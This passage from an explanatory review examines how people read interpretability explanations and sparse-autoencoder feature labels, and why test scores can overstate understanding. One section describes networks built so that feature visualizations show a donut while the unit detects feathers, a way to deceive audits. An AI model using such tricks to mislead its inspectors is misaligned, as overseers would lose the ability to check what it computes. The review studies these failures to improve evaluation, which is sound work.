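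Rules that leave out race can match a model that uses it because other variables carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a simple case that the match can be perfect. Suppose two variables, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation predicts 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation then predicts every output correctly but uses the wrong variable. The X-ray example works the same way, except that disease and machine agree in only 80 percent of cases.

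The students were right that a bail model should not use race, but they wrongly assumed that a model doesn't use a variable if the explanation leaves it out, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. A student who applied the third set of rules carefully would have predicted 98.2 percent of the model's outputs and still been wrong about what produced them. The study had no group without legal training, so it doesn't show whether that training made people easier or harder to mislead.

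Six other students could use an interactive tool to explore different explanations of the same model. Such a tool can, for example, show how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that experts are harder to mislead when they can ask their own questions.

### Data scientists and their own tools

Clinicians and law students know the field a model is used in, but data scientists know how models work, which should make them better at reading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two common tools, either a display of a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable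 or SHAP, which gives each variable a share of the credit for a prediction.

The task contained six problems that data scientists often face, most of which Kaur and colleagues had planted in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

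In a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts with rearranged variable names, so that the least important variables appeared most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds considered it more ready than not. Participants answered questions about what the charts showed, such as which variable was third most important, equally well with true and false charts, so people can evidently read a chart correctly without noticing that its content is wrong.

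Only 5.6 percent of participants could accurately describe the score in a chart that explained a single prediction, and 1.9 percent could do so for the other charts. Many thought the score was the model's prediction.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) also reports that more experienced users of SHAP interpreted its explanations better. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, more experienced people had less confidence in both the explanations and the model. These relationships were weak, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.27, and Kaur and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. Individuals also differed a great deal. One participant with two months of experience worried about the jump in predictions around age 38, while another with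 four years of experience saw nothing wrong with the false charts.

### What this implies for internal features

The clinicians, law students and data scientists all saw explanations of a model's outputs, not of its internal features, so the effects may differ in size for feature labels. A label such as "kidney stones" is much easier to read than a SHAP chart, which removes one source of error.

A clinician can compare a model's diagnosis with the patient's actual disease but has no such right answer for a feature's activity, which may be a worse source of error. If the feature responds to the type of machine, a radiologist's training won't show that the label "pneumonia" is wrong. A label can also leave out what matters, as the explanations of the bail model did, and an expert may find such a label more convincing because it names the kind of thing a good model ought to detect.

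### Interpretability researchers as readers

Interpretability researchers and other AI experts have read internal features directly. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of feature label with 24 AI experts from their own organization. They compared ordinary one-sentence descriptions with structured labels that combined a few fixed elements, such as an exact word, a word in all its forms or a category such as colors. The 12 features came from GPT-2, an early language model, and each expert read three labels of each kind, each for a different feature.

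For each label, the experts wrote three phrases that they expected to activate the feature and one near miss that they expected to leave it inactive. Boggust and colleagues ran these phrases through the model and calculated a score:

score = max[a(p₁), a(p₂), a(p₃)] − a(c)

Here, a is the feature's activity, p₁ to p₃ are the three phrases, and c is the near miss. This task is harder than activation prediction because experts have to find the limits of the feature themselves instead of judging someone else's examples. The scoring is generous because only the best of the three phrases counts. This keeps accidents in how the model splits text into tokens from lowering the score, but it also means an expert can score well with two bad guesses.

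Experts scored at least as well with the structured labels as with the ordinary ones on nine of the 12 features. With about six experts per label, the results for single features are uncertain, and Boggust and colleagues intended the study mainly to show how people interpret labels. In one example, a feature was active on forms of the phrase "expected to", and the ordinary label added that this phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One expert therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, because the sentence doesn't anticipate anything. The feature was still strongly active on it, because it responded to the words rather than their meaning.

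Shorter labels could also mislead. After reading the structured label for a days-of-the-week feature, many experts wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The ordinary label mentioned days "indicating specific events", which led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more.

Boggust and colleagues chose only features for which both kinds of label had done well in an automated test, and they checked the labels by hand. The experts therefore never had to recognize a bad label. The study also had no lay group, so it shows that AI experts can misread good labels, but not whether they do so less often than other people.

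### Labels that influence the reader

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study mainly about bad labels. Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience used a program to check the labels of SAE features from the language model Gemma 2. For each feature, the program displayed texts that activated the feature, labels from three language models and automatic scores for those labels. The experts decided whether the labels fitted and, if not, what had gone wrong. Each spent about two hours categorising between 85 and 106 features by hand. A simple classifier then extended their decisions to the rest of the 16,384 features.

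Knowledge of models can help an expert interpret features. In one case, a feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and a similar feature was active on "state". Each label looked fine by itself, but an expert who compared them saw that the first feature covered every such word except "state", an exception with no apparent meaning. Researchers know that SAEs sometimes divide a concept arbitrarily like this, but a subject expert would probably have no reason to look for it.

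Two of the three experts formed their own idea from the texts before reading a summary of what the three labels had in common. The third, P2, usually read the summary first. For one feature, the summary was the word "missing". P2 searched the texts for this idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. Later, P2 noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the labels. P2 reversed two more decisions in the same way.

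Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, where the first piece of information has too much influence on a later judgment. They recommend that experts study the texts before seeing any label. This is sensible, but the evidence is thin. The experts chose the order themselves, so P2 may have differed from the others in other ways. In the example, the summary led P2 to reject good labels because P2 first understood "missing" too narrowly. It would be more worrying if an expert read a bad label first and accepted it. An expert who never noticed the mistake would not reverse the judgment, so anchoring could have been more common among all three experts than these three cases suggest.

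In the case study, the experts judged whether labels fitted texts when they could already see the texts and the feature's activity on each, so the study did not test predictions. One expert wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature became active, which would have tested a prediction.

### When experts disagree

The experts in Kim and colleagues' study agreed moderately well about the features that more than one of them had labeled by hand, with chance-corrected agreement between pairs ranging from 0.48 to 0.66. They disagreed mainly about how strict to be. One expert would consider a feature well explained when another saw too many texts that did not fit and concluded that it had no coherent pattern.

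Combining the three experts' decisions raised the score mainly by replacing the classifier's decisions with those of an expert. Kim and colleagues compared the decisions with a reference set of 233 features, which one member of the team had labeled with help from a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the five categories equal weight, single experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41, and all three together scored 0.62. The single scores included many decisions by the classifier. The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, about the same as the group. Replacing the classifier's decisions produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting added only nine. Only 33 features had labels from more than one expert, so voting could change few labels.

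A majority vote also discards information, because disagreement can have several causes:

- The label may be unclear. One of Boggust and colleagues' labels referred to time in the "p.m." format, and one expert took it to mean any time in the evening. Better wording would fix this.
- The feature may respond to unrelated things. Another feature in that paper was active on both clothing and the name Ernest. One expert might name it after clothing, while another might call it incoherent, and no single short label would satisfy both.
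- The concept may be contested, as "cribriform" is among pathologists.

Asking each radiologist two questions per example would help to separate these causes. For the "pneumonia" feature, they could first judge whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, and then predict whether the feature is active. If they disagree about the disease, the concept is hard to apply. If they agree about the disease but make different predictions, they probably understand the label differently. If they agree on both but their predictions are often wrong, the label is wrong or covers only part of what the feature responds to.

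How much experts agree also depends on what they judge. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated interpretations of 40 SAE features. They reached 92.5 percent agreement on a yes-or-no version of the question of whether an interpretation was plausible. They agreed on only 70 percent of the features (0.58 when corrected for chance) when judging whether what activates a feature matches what the feature does to the output, differs from it or is unrelated to it.

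Experts can agree on a reading that is wrong. Every radiologist might accept "pneumonia" for the feature that responds to portable machines, because they would all see that disease in the same examples. Experts can also agree because their terms are too broad to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 SAE features labeled by an expert from an earlier interpretability project. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features.

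The paper also calculates how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Picking one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplies about 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits leave a choice among about seven (2^2.85) equally likely features. This matters less if features with the same label are active on the same texts, because the label would then predict all of them equally well. But if one feature responds to plural animals and another to plural tools, even a grammar expert who reads the label "plural nouns" will wrongly expect the tools feature to be active on "horses".

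## When does a high score not show a correct reading?

A mistaken reading and a correct one lead to the same prediction on most test items. For example, a grammar expert who wrongly expects the tools feature to be active on "horses" loses a point only if the test includes that word. The clinicians in Bouchacourt and Brison's study were right on 27 of 30 passages, the best result so far for experts reading labels, but some very poor labels could also produce a score like that.

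### Rare features and false alarms

The feature was active in 15 of the 30 passages, and the clinicians' averaged answers were correct for 12 of these, a hit rate of 80 percent. The averaged answers were also correct for all 15 passages where the feature was inactive, so the false-alarm rate was zero. These rates describe the labels as a group, since each label was apparently tested on only one passage.

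Fifteen correct rejections in a row are compatible with any true false-alarm rate up to about 18 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. If clinicians wrongly expected activity on 18 percent of inactive passages, they would still get 15 in a row right about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The exact rate matters a great deal outside the test, because features are rarely active. Bouchacourt and Brison counted a feature as active on a passage if it was among the 20 strongest of 3,072. For the average feature, that is true of 0.65 percent of passages. Precision is the share of "active" predictions that turn out to be correct, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the standard formula for it:

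precision = p · h / (p · h + (1 − p) · f)

Here p is the base rate, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 ordinary passages, the average feature would be strongly active on about 65, and clinicians with a hit rate of 80 percent would identify 52 of them. The number of other passages they would wrongly identify depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Correct "active" predictions | False alarms | Precision |
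|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52 | 10 | 84% |
| 5% | 52 | 497 | 9.5% |
| 18% | 52 | 1,788 | 3% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the clinicians would have rejected all 15 inactive passages almost half the time. Their score therefore doesn't show whether the labels are usually right or nearly always wrong when they predict activity.

The actual false-alarm rate on random passages is probably near the low end, because most passages in a medical collection have nothing to do with kidney stones and any clinician would quickly reject them. But a few related passages can still lower precision sharply. Suppose 2 percent of the passages where the feature is inactive concern the kidneys, and clinicians wrongly expect activity on half of those. Their false-alarm rate is then only 1 percent, but their precision is about 34 percent. A looser definition of activity would raise precision. If all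 64 active features counted, the base rate would be 2.1 percent, and precision at a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be about 25 percent instead of 9.5. This assumes that clinicians recognize weak activity as well as strong activity, which nobody tested.

The test also detects labels that are too narrow much more easily than labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares a perfect label with two faulty ones. One covers only half of the inputs that activate the unit. The other covers all of them, plus an equal number of inputs that don't. A good measure should rank both below the perfect label. In a test like the clinicians', a reader who followed the narrow label would miss seven or eight of the 15 active passages. A reader who followed the broad label would have about a 91 percent chance of a perfect score, because the passages it wrongly covers make up less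 than 1 percent of the inactive ones. All three of the clinicians' errors suggested labels that were too narrow, but this was the only kind of fault the test was likely to reveal.

Automatic tests often share this weakness. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests each label against ten randomly chosen sentences on which the feature is inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses ten random texts and four chosen because the feature is active on them. If the feature is inactive on all the random texts, a judge who predicts "inactive" for every text is right 71 percent of the time.

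Adding more random passages is impractical in human tests, because clinicians would have to reject about 3,000 inactive passages without an error to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. It is more efficient to look for inactive passages that fit or nearly fit the label and to estimate how common they are. The formula then gives the precision in ordinary use.

### Extreme examples and narrow data

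A label can also pass a test because the test passages come from the same collection as the examples used to write the label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron.

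The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between datasets. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could have labeled the neuron "meanings of songs" and confirmed the label on new Quora questions.

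To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated one of 25 neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

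Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common, as the tokens did in Wu and colleagues' study of clinical notes. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along the same direction are about different things in different collections.

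A pattern that holds in only one collection can still be real there. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether certain words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activity rose. This was true of 27 percent of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23 percent in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4 percent in both. "Meanings of songs" may therefore fairly describe how neuron 221 responds to Quora questions, though it would be a mistake to apply that description to all text.

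The study examined only a small sample of neurons in one model, and SAE features may respond to the same things across text collections more consistently than neurons do. One of Bouchacourt and Brison's features has the label "bone", based on academic medical articles. In another collection, drawn mostly from Wikipedia, the passage that activates it most explains how bone cells regulate bone mass. However, MedGemma's predictions were clearly worse on every other collection than on the one used for the labels. Either some features respond to different things there, or the passages were harder to judge.

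Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. How much the datasets should differ depends on where people will use the model. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text and found features for specific topics such as infectious mononucleosis. If people use the model only on medical text, a label that fails on novels does no harm. But about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples in the paper's data are questions from medical entrance exams, and a label that works on these could still fail on a hospital's own notes.

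The strongest examples in a single collection can mislead too, as the image experiments with less extreme photographs showed. O'Neill and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing the examples for each label evenly from ten levels of activity, from weakest to strongest. An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), rescored its labels on random text fragments and concluded that their high scores did not come from the choice of top examples. Random fragments are a fairer sample, but a rare feature is active in few of them, so sampling by level makes better use of an expert's time.

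### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Testers usually pick passages where the feature is active and then ask whether the reader expects activity there. This method can show that the feature also responds to things the label doesn't mention, but it rarely finds texts that fit the label and leave the feature inactive.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts directly. They showed a language model 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked it for ten new ones with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method uses no label, so a bad label cannot cause a low score.

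The team applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automatic test, 82 (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A feature with a high-scoring label can therefore fail to respond to most of the texts its label describes, though this was uncommon. These figures leave out about four-fifths of the SAE's features, mainly because they responded too rarely or stopped responding when the team shortened their example texts. Results for those features may be quite different. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs.

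Tian and colleagues asked people to compare the new texts with the originals, to check whether the new texts were poor imitations. People rated 79 percent of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from texts that had activated it. Real activating texts received this rating 83 percent of the time. The failures therefore don't seem to come from poor imitation, at least in these readers' judgment. A subject expert might sometimes disagree. For example, if a feature responds only to viral hepatitis, a lay reader may think a text about alcoholic hepatitis fits just as well, but a liver specialist would see the difference.

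Sometimes the label itself is at fault because it is true of the examples but far too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Sentences written to fit the label did not activate the feature. Writing new texts from a label and running them through the model is a quick way to find this problem.

Rewording a text can change which features are active, even when the meaning stays the same. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examined SAEs that, like the one in the medical search engine, keep only a fixed number of features active. Rare features that were active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase in only 69 percent of cases. A proposed fix raised this to 75.5 percent, but it also raised activity on paraphrases of unrelated texts from 45 to 51 percent, so the gap between the two barely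 grew.

### Features with arbitrary exceptions

Some gaps are a predictable result of how SAEs learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 that is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activates a separate feature for that word. They call this absorption because the more specific feature activates in place of the general one.

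The cause is that training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction with few active features. The natural way to represent "short" would be to add two directions, one for words that begin with S and one for the word itself:

x̂ = d(S) + d(short)

But the SAE can learn a single direction that equals this sum and leave the first feature at zero. This gives exactly the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. They also showed the effect with four invented features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it learned a version of the more general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present.

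Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that the team tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing the size of the SAE or the number of active features did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* describes how a feature might be active on 95 percent of words beginning with S but miss an arbitrary 5 percent, and notes that a feature often weakens without switching off completely. *C²R* (2026) presents an SAE training method that reduces absorption, with rates below 10 percent for rare first letters such as Q, J and X.

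Medical concepts form many such hierarchies. Kidney stones are a kidney disease, so the "kidney disease" feature in the medical search engine should be active whenever the "kidney stones" feature is. It was only weakly active on the urolithiasis passage, which could be partial absorption. But the query about kidney stones activated both features fairly strongly, so the weak activation may have some other cause.

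Knowledge of the field makes this error more likely. A kidney specialist knows that stones count as kidney disease and will confidently expect the general feature to be active on passages about them, while someone who knows less might hesitate. To look for absorption, a tester could ask the specialist to list the main kidney diseases, collect passages about each, and check whether the feature is active on all of them. The tester would not discover a missing disease by selecting passages according to the feature's activity.

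### Why the strongest inputs guarantee so little

A reader who has seen the inputs that activate a unit most and least may still be unable to predict how it responds to other inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows this, concentrating on feature visualizations, the synthetic images from the experiments with image units.

They first built networks designed to produce misleading images. In one, they added a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. A small detector inside the network checks whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. For photographs, the new unit copies an existing feather unit. For synthetic images, it copies a donut unit, so the program that generates an image to maximize the new unit's activity draws a donut. The team did the same for every unit in the last layer, and the network's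 accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method needed no detector and made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy.

Only someone who can alter the network can do this, and Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether it is a realistic threat. It matters mainly for audits, where a company might have a reason to hide something. Asking people to predict the unit's activity on photographs would expose the trick, because someone who had seen the donut would expect the wrong photographs to activate the unit. But the same test would miss a network that behaved normally on the test photographs and differently elsewhere.

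The team then checked an ordinary network, Inception V1. For each class, they compared how the network processes the synthetic image with how it processes real photographs. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic image of a cat, for example, was processed no more like photographs of cats than photographs of other things were, and the similarity increased only in later layers. So even without any manipulation, the synthetic image activates a unit through largely different processing than real photographs do.

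Their theorem explains why better images would not solve the problem. Suppose a reader knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activity, and how active the unit is on each. The reader wants to predict its activity on every other input. One safe strategy is always to guess the value halfway between the two, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit f and any strategy D, there is another unit f′ with the same two extreme inputs and values for which

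largest error of D on f′ ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

For example, two units might both reach their maximum of 1 on the same picture of a feather and their minimum of 0 on the same gray square. On a photograph of a dog, one could have an activity of 1 and the other 0. The reader could not tell the units apart from the feather and the square. A second theorem shows that the reader cannot even be sure whether the activity is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold for neural networks in general, including ones trained in the usual way. The exceptions are very simple cases, such as a unit whose activity is a straight-line function of a single number.

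Extreme inputs can also be unrepresentative in a less contrived way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from Huszár about a unit that responds to random noise, such as television static. The best single input for such a unit may be a plain gray square, because gray is the average of the noisy images. Someone who saw the square would not guess that the unit detects noise.

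The theorem concerns guarantees that a strategy works for every possible unit and input, and a single failure is enough to rule one out. It doesn't show that people usually predict badly, and the units that training produces may be much easier to predict. Synthetic images did help people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, so they contain useful information about real units, at least for extreme photographs. The theorem also assumes that the reader knows only the two extremes. A test that samples inputs from the whole range of activity doesn't depend on this assumption, although its result applies only to the kind of input it sampled. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form ideas about a unit, and something else to confirm them.

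### Structure that training did not create

Even a label that predicts a feature's activity perfectly may reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Researchers had found the same problem earlier with heatmaps. Leavitt and Morcos recount that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained parameters with random ones, and many heatmap methods still produced almost the same pictures. The pictures mostly traced the edges of objects, which look meaningful to people whatever the network does.

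Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE. It then used the label to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones on which the feature was active.

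For the largest model, labels of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained version. Among the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage. Scores fell almost to chance in another control, which gave every occurrence of a word a new random code so the network could not recognize a repeated word.

A possible explanation is that even a random network turns the same word into the same pattern of activity, and different words into different patterns. An SAE can therefore find features for single words, and a label such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write and apply. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, but in the random ones they did not. So most of the labels for random networks were probably correct about when the features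 are active, but they described the text rather than anything the network had learned from it.

In a forum discussion of the paper, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring method, which rewards easy single-word features. One noted that an SAE trained on a normal model had learned a feature that tracks a word's position, which the commenter would not expect from a random network. Heap and colleagues largely agree with these critics, since they claim only that average label scores cannot show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

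Other measures do separate trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* compared trained and random versions of a Pythia model with one billion parameters. The trained model's features were much better for tasks such as recognizing the topic of a text, but their labels scored only slightly higher. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in three models' own dimensions, without an SAE. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random copies, where 0.5 is chance. Whether a random network looks interpretable therefore depends on how researchers find and score its features.

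*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model normal and made part of the SAE random instead. One version set each feature's direction at random and kept it fixed. Another did the same with the pattern that activates each feature, but let training adjust the feature's direction and how strong the match had to be. A third let training change the directions, but only within a limit. These SAEs reached an automatic label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

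The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because each version could still learn something. In the third, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. That allows a lot of learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions have a similarity close to zero. The version with random activation patterns is harder to dismiss, because a label describes what activates a feature, and in that version this was largely set at random. As with the random directions in BERT, people or language models can apparently find a description for many patterns that nobody trained the SAE to detect.

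For experts, the most direct control would be to mix in features from a copy of the model with random weights, labelled by the same procedure, without revealing which are which. If clinicians predicted these features just as accurately, their score on the real ones would be little evidence of what the model had learned. The test could also include passages that express a concept without its usual word. A random network can have a feature for the word "stones", but it can't have learned that urolithiasis means the same thing. The passage about urolithiasis is therefore much better evidence of learned structure than one that mentions kidney stones by name.

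Another check is to train the SAE again from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a random copy of GPT-2 received high label scores but did not reappear in a second SAE. But many features of trained models don't reappear either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30 percent of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features were shared across different starts. Small SAEs can be far more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which used an SAE with only 15 features, an average of 93 percent matched between runs. A feature that doesn't reappear may still be one of several equally valid descriptions of part of the model's activity. An expert who reads its label correctly has understood that particular SAE, but may have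 to start again with another one.

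## Does predicting when a feature is active show what the model uses it for?

In the medical search engine, a clinician could predict perfectly when a feature is active without knowing how it affects the ranking. The same problem exists in language models. For example, a model that continues the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" should name Mary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes SAE features of GPT-2 that each respond to one name, mainly when that name is the right answer. Anyone who knew this could presumably predict well when the features are active, and might conclude that the model depends on them to choose the name.

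Predicting when a feature is active hardly shows what the model uses it for. On sentences where a feature's name was the answer, removing the feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.67 logits on average. (Logits are a language model's scores for possible next words before they are converted into probabilities.) This roughly halves the odds of the right name over the wrong one, because e^0.67 is about 2. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that the small version of GPT-2 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one on such sentences, so it would still be about 17 times as likely after the removal. Even without fifteen of these features, the model chose the right name 98 percent of the time.

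### Features described by their effect

A feature can also have a clear effect that its label does not suggest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but makes the model more likely to write about war. The two are related, because business text often contains phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But someone who had seen only those texts would expect the feature to make the model write about markets, and nobody could work out its effect from the label "business competition".

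Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways to label a feature. The first, which is the usual one, uses the texts that activate the feature most. The second multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to compute its logits. This gives a list of the words the feature should promote, and it requires no texts. The third amplifies the feature while the model reads random texts, and lists the words whose logits change most.

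Researchers tested labels against a feature's effect by amplifying the feature while the model continued open-ended phrases such as "I think", then doing the same with two random features. A judge, usually a language model, chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features from Gemma 2, labels based on activating texts led to the right choice in 49 percent of cases, compared with 55 to 57 percent for the two kinds of label based on effects. But for similar features of GPT-2, all three kinds scored between 43 and 44 percent. Labels based on effects were usually worse at describing which texts activate a feature, and combinations of both kinds did best overall.

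The team also compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand. They were similar in 41 percent of cases. In 23 percent, the effect was a broader version of what activated the feature. In another 23 percent, each description covered a different aspect. For example, one feature was active on references to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. In the remaining 13 percent, the descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed the tests of both activity and effect, so it provides little evidence about features with a bad label.

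Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the mismatch depends on a feature's layer. They scored each feature on whether the words that activate it are also the words its direction promotes, and on whether amplifying it makes those promoted words more likely. Among 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both. Early layers mostly had features that match the input, and late layers had features that affect the output. Middle-layer features tended to score low on both.

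One early feature responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a late feature that promotes "hair" led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Changing a model's output by amplifying features is called steering. When Arad and colleagues used only features with a sufficiently large effect, their score on a steering test rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to lower scores from an earlier study. A low effect score doesn't prove that a feature does nothing, because the score counts only the words that the feature's direction was supposed to promote.

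### Removing and amplifying a feature

To find out what a feature does, researchers change its activity and let the rest of the model run as usual. The two basic interventions are:

removal: h′ = h − z·d

amplification: h′ = h + s·z_max·d

Here h is the layer's activity, z is the feature's activity on this input, and d is the feature's direction. In amplification, z_max is a high value of the feature's activity and s sets the strength.

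According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if removing a feature destroys a behavior, the model needed the feature for that behavior, at least on the inputs tested. If the behavior doesn't change, the conclusion is less clear. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which removing a single feature rarely changed the behavior that the researchers knew it was tied to. Removal tends to understate a feature's role because other features may carry the same information, and the model can often recover it from another word in the text.

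Amplifying a feature shows what it can do, but it may push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces. The result also depends on the strength of the amplification. Even the "hair" feature made the model write nothing but "hair" when Arad and colleagues amplified it too much. The result depends on the direction of the push as well. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a small artificial network whose first version could push a feature in the wrong direction. In one case it measured an effect of exactly zero, because the network's last step cuts off negative values.

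A tester can turn either intervention into a prediction question for an expert. The expert predicts how a change to the feature affects the output, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues, in the experiment with covered photographs, asked how a change to the input affects a unit. For removal, the tester can show the expert two outputs and ask which will change more. In Bouchacourt and Brison's medical search engine, for example, the outputs could be the scores of two passages for the query about kidney stones and quality of life. A clinician would read the label "kidney disease" and predict whether removing that feature lowers the score of the urolithiasis passage or the hyperparathyroidism passage more.

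If the engine does not rescale the codes after the feature is removed, the score of the hyperparathyroidism passage falls more than that of the urolithiasis passage. The feature contributes about 0.07 (0.255 × 0.270) to the first score and only about 0.02 (0.255 × 0.078) to the second. Most clinicians would probably choose the urolithiasis passage instead, because stones are a kidney disease and primary hyperparathyroidism is a disorder of glands in the neck.

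Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test for amplification, a choice among three sets of texts, would work with experts almost unchanged. Graduate students tried it on 100 features and did worse than a language model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to notice subtle changes across several texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), language models answer more open-ended questions, such as how the output would change if a feature were added at certain words. Open-ended answers can show more of what someone understands, but they are harder to score than a choice between fixed options.

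The options should include "no noticeable change" so that an expert who correctly suspects that the model barely uses a feature can say so. The tester also needs a standard for what counts as a change, since removing almost any active feature will alter the output slightly. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) offers a reasonable one. It counts a feature as having a causal role only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the effect of control features that are active equally often, and is specific to the concept in question.

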